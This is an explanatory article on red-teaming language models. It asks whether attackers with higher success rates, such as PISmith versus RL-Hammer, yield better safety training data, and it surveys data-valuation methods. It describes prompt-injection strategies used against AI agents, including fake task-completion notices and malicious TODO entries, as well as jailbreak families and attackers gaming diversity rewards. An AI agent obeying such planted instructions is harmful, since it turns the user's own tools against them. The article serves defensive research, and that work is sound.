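# Why the most successful red-team attacks may not be the best safety training data

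## How red-team findings become safety training data

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it, by hand or with another model, to find its failures before someone else does. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, do this to learn how safe a model is and to get training data to fix its failures. A successful attack shows a situation in which the model behaves badly, and the developer can train the model on that situation until it behaves better.

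A developer with more than one source of attacks has to choose which to use as training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model was working as an agent, meaning it could read outside material and call software tools to finish a task for a user. The attackers planted malicious instructions in what it read. Over 560 simulated assignments, PISmith got the agent to carry out the malicious task at least once in 68.75% of them, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. PISmith also produced more working attacks, 7,132 against 4,282. These figures don't measure whether training on either set would make the agent safer, though they appear to favor PISmith's for a developer with the budget to train on only one.

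### From crowdworkers to trained attackers

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats during the Cold War. Definitions of AI red-teaming differ on whether it includes updating the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure, and *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) also includes the developer's next step of updating the model to avoid the harmful outputs.

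Retraining a model on the attacks that fooled it is a practice older than today's chatbots. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied a routine from software security to a classifier, a program that labelled messages as safe or offensive. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive and earned a point whenever the classifier called one safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it and had the workers try again. Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 to 1.6.

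As a control in the same experiment, other workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and the researchers trained a second series of classifiers on those. They compared the two series on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or raises false alarms. On messages that had fooled a classifier, the classifiers trained on fooling messages scored 67.6 and those trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. On ordinary offensive messages, they scored 83.7 and 88.0 respectively. Training on successful attacks therefore taught the classifiers something that ordinary examples did not, at least about attacks of the same sort. Some of the gain was lost when workers could place their message inside a conversation, where a harmless sentence can become cruel as a reply, and their average score rose back to 2.89.

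In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) targeted the chatbot instead of the classifier. Their crowdworkers goaded chatbots into unsafe replies over 5,784 dialogues, and the researchers used the results to train a better filter for the chatbot's replies. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the picks to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used those scores to train the chatbot. Since every turn produced a pick, even a failed attack could contribute to the training. About 50 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects their habits.

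Human effort limits this process, so Perez, Huang and colleagues tried to automate it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. From a one-line prompt, the first model produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Some failures could be fixed directly. For example, one offensive joke appeared 546 times in the chatbot's training data, and a developer could delete it. For the rest, the researchers proposed training the chatbot on its failures, which they called "blue teaming", but they did not test this.

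*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has used trained attackers to train each production model since GPT-5.2. The latest attacker learned by playing against defenders that were also learning. One reason it gives for using trained attackers is that people and models not trained to attack produce too few attacks, so a model quickly learns to resist those particular patterns but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

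### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and rewords a request or presents it as fiction until the model provides something the developer trained it to withhold. The user is usually the victim in a prompt injection. Someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read on the user's behalf, and the agent follows them. This works because language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from the data they are processing, as He and colleagues note. Usage is not quite settled. Wallace and colleagues call these hidden attacks "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" prompt injection for attacks the user types to override the developer's rules.

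Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different training because they call for different behaviour. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing. An agent that finds a planted instruction in an email has to ignore it and still use the rest of the email to do what the user asked. If training teaches the agent to stop whenever something looks suspicious, it will resist attacks but fail to complete the user's task.

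### From an attack to a training example

The loop starts with attacks, which can be written by a person, by a language model on request, or by a model trained to write them. Researchers who only want to measure a trained attacker usually test the finished version. Developers who want training data keep the successful attacks from its entire training run, according to He and colleagues.

Next, a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. For an agent in a simulated environment, the judge can often be a program that checks, for example, whether money reached the attacker's account. For a chatbot, the judge is a person, a classifier or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns that automatic judges are often poor measures of what the developer means by a failure. It cites one that counted replies containing only an end-of-text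 marker as successful attacks. Such errors inflate the success rate and add attacks to the training set that never exposed a failure.

Training on a successful attack requires a good response to pair with it, or a way of recognising one. For jailbreak-style attacks, the response is typically a refusal. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) have the attacked model write its own refusals. They keep the prompts whose replies a classifier scores as harmful enough, then give each prompt back to the model with an instruction to refuse. For prompt injection, a refusal would be the wrong response to teach. He and colleagues instead run the agent on the same assignment with the injection removed, and use its recorded actions as the correct response to the version with the injection.

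Then the developer trains the model, usually mixing in ordinary tasks so that it stays useful, and tests it again. Retesting on the training attacks shows little more than that the model has learned those attacks. He and colleagues therefore test on a different set of tasks, with three attack methods not used in training, and separately count how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish. The developer can then repeat the process. Yun and colleagues reset their attacker to its starting point each time they have hardened the target, so that it does not keep targeting former weaknesses.

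### Copying a response and rewarding a try

Developers have two main ways to do the training step. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate a supplied response by making that response more probable when the attack appears. This requires a complete good response for every attack, and the model learns only from that response. When an agent departs from the recorded steps partway through a task, nothing in the data shows it how to recover.

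Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example response to copy. The model makes its own attempts at the attacked task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For prompt injection, He and colleagues give an attempt a score of 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the planted one, and 0 otherwise. This score is coarse, because an agent that ignores the injection but gives up before finishing the user's task gets the same 0 as an agent that obeys the attacker, even though the two need to learn quite different things.

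Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Attackers can learn the same way, with the reward reversed. PISmith and RL-Hammer both use GRPO and give the attacker a basic reward of 1 when the target agent carries out the planted task.

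### How the success rate became the headline

Red-teaming used to produce mainly descriptions of how a model could be attacked and what it did in response. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a shift towards numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. People wanted to know whether one model was safer than another or a new attack better than an old one, and they couldn't work that out from a list of anecdotes.

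Early attack success rates were hard to compare across papers. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the success rate the primary measure of a red-teaming method, but they found at least nine different ways of running the evaluation in earlier papers. One neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's reply, could change the result by up to 30%. They created a common benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Standardising the success rate made it more useful and also more central to the field. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) says the field has coalesced around this measure, but notes that definitions still vary and that a high rate can hide a lack of variety among the attacks.

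Automation made attack success rate a more important measure. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward, and success is the obvious one. The success rate readers use to judge an automated red team is therefore often close to what its developers trained it to maximise.

The success rate can then easily become a measure of training data as well. He et al. describe the usually unstated assumption that a red team that succeeds more often has uncovered more vulnerabilities, so training on its findings gives a more robust model. Developers describe their own work in similar terms. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents automated red-teaming as a way to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it trains new versions against its "best automated attacker" and prioritizes attacks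 that currently defeat them.

This is reasonable, because a model that already withstands an attack gains little from more training on it, and the 2019 classifier experiment found a real benefit in training on messages that had got through. But that experiment compared attacks selected for success with unselected messages. It did not compare red teams with different success rates. A higher success rate means better training data only if the additional successes come from weaknesses that the other team's attacks missed and the fixes hold against attacks that neither team has tried, and the success rate doesn't measure either condition.

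A red-team model can achieve a high success rate by repeating one kind of question, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022. They used reinforcement learning to make their question-writing model better at provoking offensive replies from a chatbot. In the setting that constrained the model least to its original behaviour, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but about 78% contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. Before this training, only 3.7% of the model's questions had succeeded, but those covered theft, embarrassing moments, favourite swear words and the questioner's body. Ranking the two sets by success rate would therefore favour the more repetitive one by a factor of more than ten.

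## Attack success and training value defined

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks succeed against a fixed model. Training value is how much harder the model becomes to attack after a developer trains it on those attacks. A red team can score high on one measure and low on the other.

### Two ways of counting successes

To measure an attack success rate (ASR), a researcher fixes the model, the attacker, a list of tasks and a judge, then runs the attacks. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-task rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. PISmith's 68.75% is a per-task rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, whereas the published numbers are the share of goals that the attacker achieved.

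The per-task rate rises with persistence. If each attempt on a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is only 1%, an attacker who makes 392 attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one jailbreak method got 392 replies to each harmful request and its rival got one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated attempts without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

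Two attackers can also have the same success rate per attempt but very different success rates per task. Suppose a specialist always breaks the same 20 tasks out of 100 and no others, while a generalist has a one-in-five chance of breaking any task on each try. Both succeed on 20% of attempts, but after ten tries at every task, the specialist has broken 20 tasks and the generalist about 89.

Neither rate gives the size of the training set. In the experiment by He and colleagues, PISmith broke about twice as many assignments as RL-Hammer but supplied fewer attacks per broken assignment, about 19 compared with about 23 for RL-Hammer.

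### What training value measures

Measuring training value takes held-out attacks, meaning attacks that the developer has kept out of training. For a set of training attacks S,

V(S) = held-out ASR before training − held-out ASR after training on S

If the held-out attacks succeed 60% of the time before training and 35% after, V(S) is 25 percentage points. V(S) is negative if training made the model easier to attack. Both rates have to come from the same judge and the same number of tries, or the difference may come from how successes were counted.

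V(S) depends on five things that the red team's own ASR doesn't measure. One is how the starting model responds to training. ASR measures how often the model fails now, but two models that fail equally often may differ in how easily a developer can repair them. Another is the training method. For one of the two models that He and colleagues tested, the attack set that did better under reinforcement learning did slightly worse under supervised fine-tuning.

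The responses paired with prompts in training can matter more than the prompts themselves. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned OLMo2-7B, an open language model, and altered only the responses in a selected 2.5% of the training examples. When they substituted refusals, the model's safety score on harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 0.792 to 0.880. When they gave the same prompts responses that taught the opposite behaviour, the score fell to 0.334. A red team that supplies only prompts therefore leaves open whether training on them will make the model more or less safe.

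Training value also depends on the other training data and the held-out attacks. A finding adds little if the training set already contains something very similar, and it has no measured value if no held-out attack uses the weakness it exposes. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) made the general point that the value of a piece of data in machine learning depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data.

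### Two red teams and four weaknesses

Suppose a model has four weaknesses, and training fixes a weakness once the training set contains ten examples of it. Later attacks each use one weakness and are split evenly among the four. An attack succeeds if training has not fixed the weakness it uses.

Team A breaks 70 of 100 tasks, all through weakness 1. Team B breaks 33 tasks, 11 each through weaknesses 1, 2 and 3. Team A's attack success rate (ASR) is more than twice Team B's.

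| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken, out of 100 | 70 | 33 |
| Weaknesses that training closes | 1 | 3 |
| Later attacks that still succeed | 75% | 25% |
| Average training value | 25 points | 75 points |
| Success of an attacker who tries all four weaknesses | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-case training value | 0 | 0 |

Sixty of Team A's successes do not improve the defence, because ten were enough to fix weakness 1. Training on Team B's smaller collection blocks three times as many later attacks.

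The last two rows concern an adaptive attacker, who changes approach when an attack fails. This attacker gets through both trained models because weakness 4 is open in both. Team B's data therefore has higher training value on average, but not in the worst case. Adding ten examples of weakness 4 to Team B's data would close its model's last gap and stop the adaptive attacker, but Team A's model would still have weaknesses 2 and 3 after the same addition.

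The example is built to favour Team B, and a small change would reverse the result. If training needed twelve examples to close a weakness instead of ten, Team B's eleven examples of each weakness would close none of them, and the value of its data would drop from 75 points to 0. Team A's would stay at 25. Covering more weaknesses helps only when there are still enough examples of each for the training method to learn from.

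### The assumption as four premises

The belief that a more successful red team supplies better training data rests on four premises:

1. More successes reveal more weaknesses.
2. Training closes the weaknesses that the attacks reveal.
3. The repair carries over to attacks the model has not seen.
4. The repair costs little elsewhere.

Team A violates the premise about revealing weaknesses, because its successes all have one cause. Judge errors can add successes that reveal no weakness at all. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true success rate and the rate a judge will report on average:

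reported ASR = (share of real successes caught) × (true ASR) + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − true ASR)

If an attacker succeeds on 10% of attempts, and a judge catches every success but also marks one in ten failures as a success, the reported success rate is 19%. Nearly half of the "successes" that enter the training set are then attacks that failed, and this share grows as the true success rate falls.

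Training can also fail to fix a weakness that the attacks have revealed. There may be too few examples, as with Team B at a threshold of twelve, or the responses may teach the wrong thing. In group-based reinforcement learning such as GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so an attack that always succeeds can be useless for this kind of training until the model starts to resist it occasionally.

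Training on successful attacks may teach an agent to resist those attacks without protecting it against others. He and colleagues describe two strategies that recur in prompt injections. In one, the injected text pretends that the agent's current task is finished and then issues new instructions. In the other, it presents the malicious task as a workflow entry, such as a TODO item. An agent trained on hundreds of false completion notices may learn to ignore them but still obey TODO items. It may even learn to distrust only the phrases in its training set. Similarly, in the 2019 classifier experiment, the advantage of training on messages that fooled the classifier did not extend to ordinary offensive messages.

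The premise about side effects needs its own measurement, because V(S) doesn't include them. Data that trained a model to refuse every request would have an excellent training value, but the model would be useless. When Luo and colleagues raised OLMo2-7B's safety score by teaching it to refuse, its score on XSTest, a test for needless refusal of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Side effects can also appear on subjects unrelated to the training. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted a simplified stand-in for a model's refusal behaviour and estimated how individual safety examples changed it. A single training pair about violent content also shifted the weight on unrelated features, such as those for copyright requests.

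If any one premise fails, attack success no longer implies training value. Each premise can also fail while the others hold, so a red team that finds many different weaknesses may still get poor results if the training is too narrow or too costly.

### Retraining without a finding

The direct way to value a finding is to train the model with it and without it. If D is the full training set and i is one finding, its leave-one-out value is

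LOO(i) = V(D) − V(D without i)

The formula works equally well when i is a whole set, such as everything one red team found.

Measuring this for single findings takes many training runs, and the results are noisy. A set of 7,132 attacks would require 7,133 runs. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) notes that, because of this randomness, each comparison needs several runs to estimate the expected change. The effect of one attack among thousands will often be smaller than the differences between runs. Luo and colleagues removed one source of noise by presenting the training data in the same order every time.

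More runs cannot solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose two injections tell the agent in almost the same words that its task is finished, and either one is enough to close a weakness worth 25 points. If the developer removes one, the other still closes the weakness, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. A developer who deleted both because of those values would reopen the weakness and lose all 25 points.

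The same is true of Team B's whole collection. It has eleven examples of each weakness and training needs ten, so removing any single finding changes nothing. Each of the 33 findings therefore has a leave-one-out value of 0, although together they are worth 75 points. If the team had found exactly ten examples of each weakness, removing any one would reopen a weakness. Each of the 30 findings would then have a value of 25 points, and these values would add up to 750 points for a collection worth 75. Adding one example per weakness lowers the sum from 750 to 0 without changing the defence.

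*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves the zero result for a simple general model. The model divides a pool of examples into groups whose members are interchangeable, and one example is enough to cover its whole group. If every group has at least two members, every example in the pool has a leave-one-out value of exactly 0. Automated attackers that reword one strategy thousands of times produce data that nearly fits this model.

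### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took up a technique from statistics that estimates leave-one-out values without retraining. It starts from a trained model and works out how the model would change if one training example counted very slightly more. For a training example z and a test example t, the influence is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

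L is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the error on z changes as the model's parameters change, which determines the direction in which training on z moves them. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse adjusts that movement for how strongly the rest of the data constrains it. ∇L(t) converts the movement into a change in the error on t. Removing z from a set of n examples changes the error on t by about −I(z, t)/n.

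The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss and that removing the example makes only a small difference. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actually retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Developers add or drop red-team attacks by the thousand, so the estimates also need to work for groups of examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* by removing groups of related examples, up to a quarter of the training data, from simple classifiers. The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order but mostly understated the size of the effect.

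Koh, Ang and colleagues also applied the method to a language dataset written by crowdworkers, and found that a worker's influence was unrelated to how many examples the worker had contributed. In a second dataset, labelled by automatic rules, a rule's influence did grow with the number of examples it labelled. A developer therefore can't judge the value of a contribution from the number of examples alone.

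Large language models make all the assumptions behind influence functions harder to satisfy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that changing a model's parameters may not change its behaviour. The last problem is worse in safety because an agent either sends the money or doesn't, and a training example can lower the loss on an attack without changing that decision. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reported more favourable results. They retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data and found that "influential" examples were relevant on average, though they did not always contain the property under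 study.

Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of the safety training examples that influence functions rated as most helpful for refusal. If the influence scores were right, the model should have refused more, but its safety score on harmful jailbreak prompts fell from 0.792 to 0.779. Deleting the examples rated most harmful should also have helped, but gave 0.784. Rewriting the responses of the "helpful" examples as refusals gave the 0.880 reported above, while the same rewriting on randomly chosen examples gave only 0.795. The influence scores were therefore useful for identifying prompts where a better response would make a difference, even though they were a poor measure of the existing examples' value. A developer might use them to decide which red-team findings deserve carefully written responses.

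Other recent work applies attribution to data that makes a model worse. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones and traced a fine-tuned model's harmful replies back to them with nearly 100% precision. *Concept Influence* (2026) studied narrow training sets, such as insecure code, that cause a model to misbehave more widely. The researchers ranked the examples by influence, filtered the data by rank and retrained the model to check the ranking. Examples from the same category differed in how much misbehaviour they caused. Planted harmful examples stand out from clean data, though, and attribution is harder among a thousand successful attacks that all look alike.

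The methods also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports a preferred claim about the data. A red-team vendor who reports influence scores as proof of value would need to back them with at least some retraining.

### Shapley values

Leave-one-out gives near-duplicates no credit because it always asks what a finding adds last. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou brought from game theory to training data, averages over every position. Imagine adding the findings to an empty training set one at a time, in a random order, and noting how much V rises when finding i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all possible orders. With n findings in total, that equals

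φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of findings in S.

Each of the two near-duplicates comes before the other in half of the orders, where it adds 25 points by closing the weakness. In the other half it comes second and adds nothing. Each therefore averages 12.5 points, and the two values add up to the pair's 25 points.

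The same calculation works for whole red teams. Team A alone is worth 25 points, Team B alone is worth 75, and the two together are also worth 75, because Team B already covers weakness 1. Team A adds 25 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 12.5. Team B adds 75 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 62.5. Leave-one-out would give Team A 0 points and Team B 50, and neither team would get credit for the 25 points that either could have supplied.

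Ghorbani and Zou showed that, up to a constant factor, this is the only scheme that meets three conditions. Data that never changes performance gets no value, data with identical effects gets identical value, and if the performance measure is a sum of parts, an example's value is the sum of its values for each part. In their experiments, mislabelled examples tended to have the lowest values, so the values might help find attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successes. They also valued each of 22 British health centres by how much its patient data helped predict colon cancer. One had a clearly negative value, meaning that its data made the prediction worse.

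An exact calculation needs a training run for every possible subset of findings, and the number of subsets doubles with each finding added. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the average by sampling random orders and stopping early in each one once further data hardly changes the result. Even this is impractical for thousands of separate attacks in most language-model training. The exact calculation for two red teams needs only three training runs and a test of the original model, and for ten families of attack it needs at most 1,024 runs. Both also need repeat runs to average out the noise.

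Shapley values divide credit fairly among training examples, but the examples with the highest values can be redundant as a set. In Bai and Zhi's model, each example in a group of m interchangeable examples worth ρ in total has a Shapley value of ρ/m. If all groups are equal, every example has the same score, and picking the highest scores amounts to picking at random. With ten groups, a very large pool and a budget of ten examples, that covers about 6.5 groups on average. Choosing each example for what it adds to those already chosen covers all ten. In a test on real image data with ten classes, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 classes, while the step-by-step method covered 9.7. The advantage disappears when the model's internal representation doesn't separate the groups that matter, which is a serious limitation for attacks whose wording hides their strategy.

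Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas directly to jailbreaks in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*. They took ten families of attack, such as role-play and requests in Base64 code, and treated each family as a player to be credited for the safety it adds. They adversarially trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on various subsets of the families and fitted a predictor to the results. About 200 subsets were enough to predict the safety of unseen ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured values.

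Their comparison with ASR used a lighter defence, which puts example attacks into the model's prompt without changing its parameters. The ranking of families by ASR and the ranking by the protection each gave on its own had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but ranked second for protection. Ten families are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the protection scores were close together, with 0.904 for the best family and 0.846 for the seventh. The result fits the argument that attack success and defensive value are different, but it doesn't measure how much they differ when the attacks are used for training.

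In another test with the same kind of defence, Zhou and colleagues chose small sets of families for Ministral-3-8B. The two families with the highest ASR scored 0.572 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to help, while random pairs averaged 0.618 and the pair chosen for its joint effect scored 0.854. With four families, the highest-ASR set scored 0.861, compared with 0.534 for random sets and 0.940 for the best set. The winning sets had an advantage because the step-by-step method chose them using the same measure on which they were compared. That measure gives 80% of its weight to resisting attacks and 20% to answering harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 0.8, higher than most of the sets in the comparison.

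## A direct test with prompt-injection attacks

When PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on about twice as many of the 560 training assignments. He et al. then tested how useful each attacker's successful attacks were as training data. They trained separate copies of the model on the two sets of attacks, then attacked the copies with three methods that neither attacker had used. After reinforcement learning, the most effective of those methods succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

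### How the test worked

Early in training, RL-Hammer and PISmith both fail on almost every attempt against a well-defended target, so they have little to learn from. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trained RL-Hammer against an easy target and a defended one at the same time, so that methods it learned on the easy target could carry over to the defended one. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used a single target. It gave the attacker a bonus for varied wording while successes were rare, and gave the rare successes extra weight. Across 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model hardened against prompt injection, a single PISmith attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer.

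Yin et al. suggested that PISmith could also help train defences by having an attacker and a defender learn together, but they had not tried it. He et al. used a simpler method, training each attacker for 250 steps against a fixed model and adding every successful attack to a training set.

The 560 training assignments came from AgentDyn, a set of simulated shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. Each assignment pairs a user's task with a malicious task that the attacker tries to slip in. He and colleagues ran both attackers against two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attackers' results were much closer on the Llama model, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the assignments and collected 1,783 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and collected 1,671. The researchers then trained each model on each attacker's set of attacks, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning,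 producing eight hardened agents.

They tested the agents on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with ten each from its banking, Slack, travel and office-work tasks. One of the three test attacks, ChatInject, is fixed and imitates chat formatting. The other two are adaptive searches, in which a language model keeps rewriting an injection in response to what the agent does. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites and drops the weak branches, while genetic search creates new attacks from earlier ones. Each search makes up to about 250 attempts at a task pair and stops at its first success. The worst-case ASR is the share of the 40 pairs broken by the most successful of the three attacks.

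Because the searches take a lot of compute, He and colleagues chose pairs that simpler attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B. Results on these known weak spots will tend to overstate how often attacks succeed across the whole benchmark. The two benchmarks also share some tools, such as email and banking, and some of their malicious tasks have similar goals, so the test is more familiar to the trained agents than the change of benchmark suggests.

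### Nineteen failures against eleven

With 40 pairs, each failure is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the results are easier to judge as counts. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two failure rates p₁ and p₂, calculated as

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/40 + p₂(1 − p₂)/40 ]

| Model and training method | Failures after PISmith's data | Failures after RL-Hammer's data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
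|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) | +20 (−1 to +41) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 5 (12.5%) | 6 (15.0%) | −2.5 (−18 to +13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (25.0%) | +2.5 (−17 to +22) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 8 (20.0%) | 6 (15.0%) | +5 (−12 to +22) |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings. If each setting were a coin toss, three or more would go against PISmith 31% of the time. All four intervals include zero. The largest gap, 19 failures against 11, has a p-value of 0.11 on Fisher's exact test, meaning that two equally robust agents would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Across all four settings, agents trained on PISmith's attacks failed 43 times and agents trained on RL-Hammer's failed 33 times, but most of that difference comes from the setting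 with the largest gap. Without it, the totals are 24 and 22 out of 120.

A paired test would make better use of the data, since both agents faced the same 40 pairs. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which two agents had different outcomes. *Learning to Inject*, which evaluates another trained attacker on AgentDojo, reports this test. For 19 failures against 11, the p-value could range from 0.008, if the PISmith-trained agent failed on every pair the other agent failed on plus eight more, to 0.20, if the two agents failed on entirely different pairs. He and colleagues report only the totals, which aren't enough to calculate the exact p-value.

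The test has other sources of uncertainty that these calculations don't include. It has fewer than 40 independent trials, because all ten Slack pairs use the same malicious task and seven of the ten travel pairs share another. He and colleagues also report only one result for each setting, so their results don't show how much outcomes vary between training runs.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows how much the test itself can affect the results. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on RL-Hammer's attacks and some template attacks. Genetic search broke that agent on 40.0% of 40 AgentDojo pairs, compared with a worst-case figure of 15.0% in the later study for Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on RL-Hammer's attacks. The experiments differed in their training data and in how the researchers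 chose the pairs, but the 25-point gap is still larger than any gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

The Llama results are weaker evidence about attack success than they seem, because the two attackers broke similar numbers of the 560 assignments (153 and 141), leaving almost no advantage to carry over. PISmith does look stronger on Llama when measured by success per attempt. It made 64 attempts per step while RL-Hammer made 128, so over 250 steps PISmith succeeded on about 11% of its attempts and RL-Hammer on about 5%. On Qwen3-4B, the rates are about 45% and 13%.

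Qwen3-4B is therefore the real test, and its results differ by training method. If more successful attacks made better training data, PISmith's data should have produced clearly safer agents under both methods. It produced one fewer failure under fine-tuning and eight more under reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that doubling the attack success rate did not greatly improve robustness, but only weak evidence that PISmith's data was worse.

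### A dictionary of attack strategies

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. Rewarding only success gives an attacker little incentive to find another strategy once one works. Both attackers have been trained with incentives for variety, but these measure variety in wording rather than strategy. PISmith's variety bonus also shrinks as its success rate rises, and Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer could satisfy diversity rewards by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

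The team's earlier experiment had produced a similar result. After training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the agent's average failure rate across five unseen families of fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but its failure rate against one of those families rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The team attributed the increase to the concentration of the training attacks on two templates.

To test the explanation in the later study, He and colleagues needed a way to compare strategies without being misled by wording. Two injections can share almost no words and still redirect an agent in the same way, while details such as email addresses can make unrelated attacks look alike. Their method has four steps:

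1. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes a short, task-neutral explanation of how it redirects the agent. An injection that combines several strategies gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, turns each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 basic vectors, the "strategy primitives", that can be combined to rebuild all the explanations.
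4. A language model gives each primitive a name and description, based on the explanations closest to it, and the program merges near-duplicates.

The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of X are the explanations, the algorithm chooses a dictionary D and a table of weights Γ to minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations from the dictionary. The second penalizes the weights so that the algorithm uses only a few primitives for each explanation. An injection that claims the user's task is finished and also presents the malicious task as a workflow entry could then appear as a combination of two known strategies, while a simpler method might count it as a new strategy.

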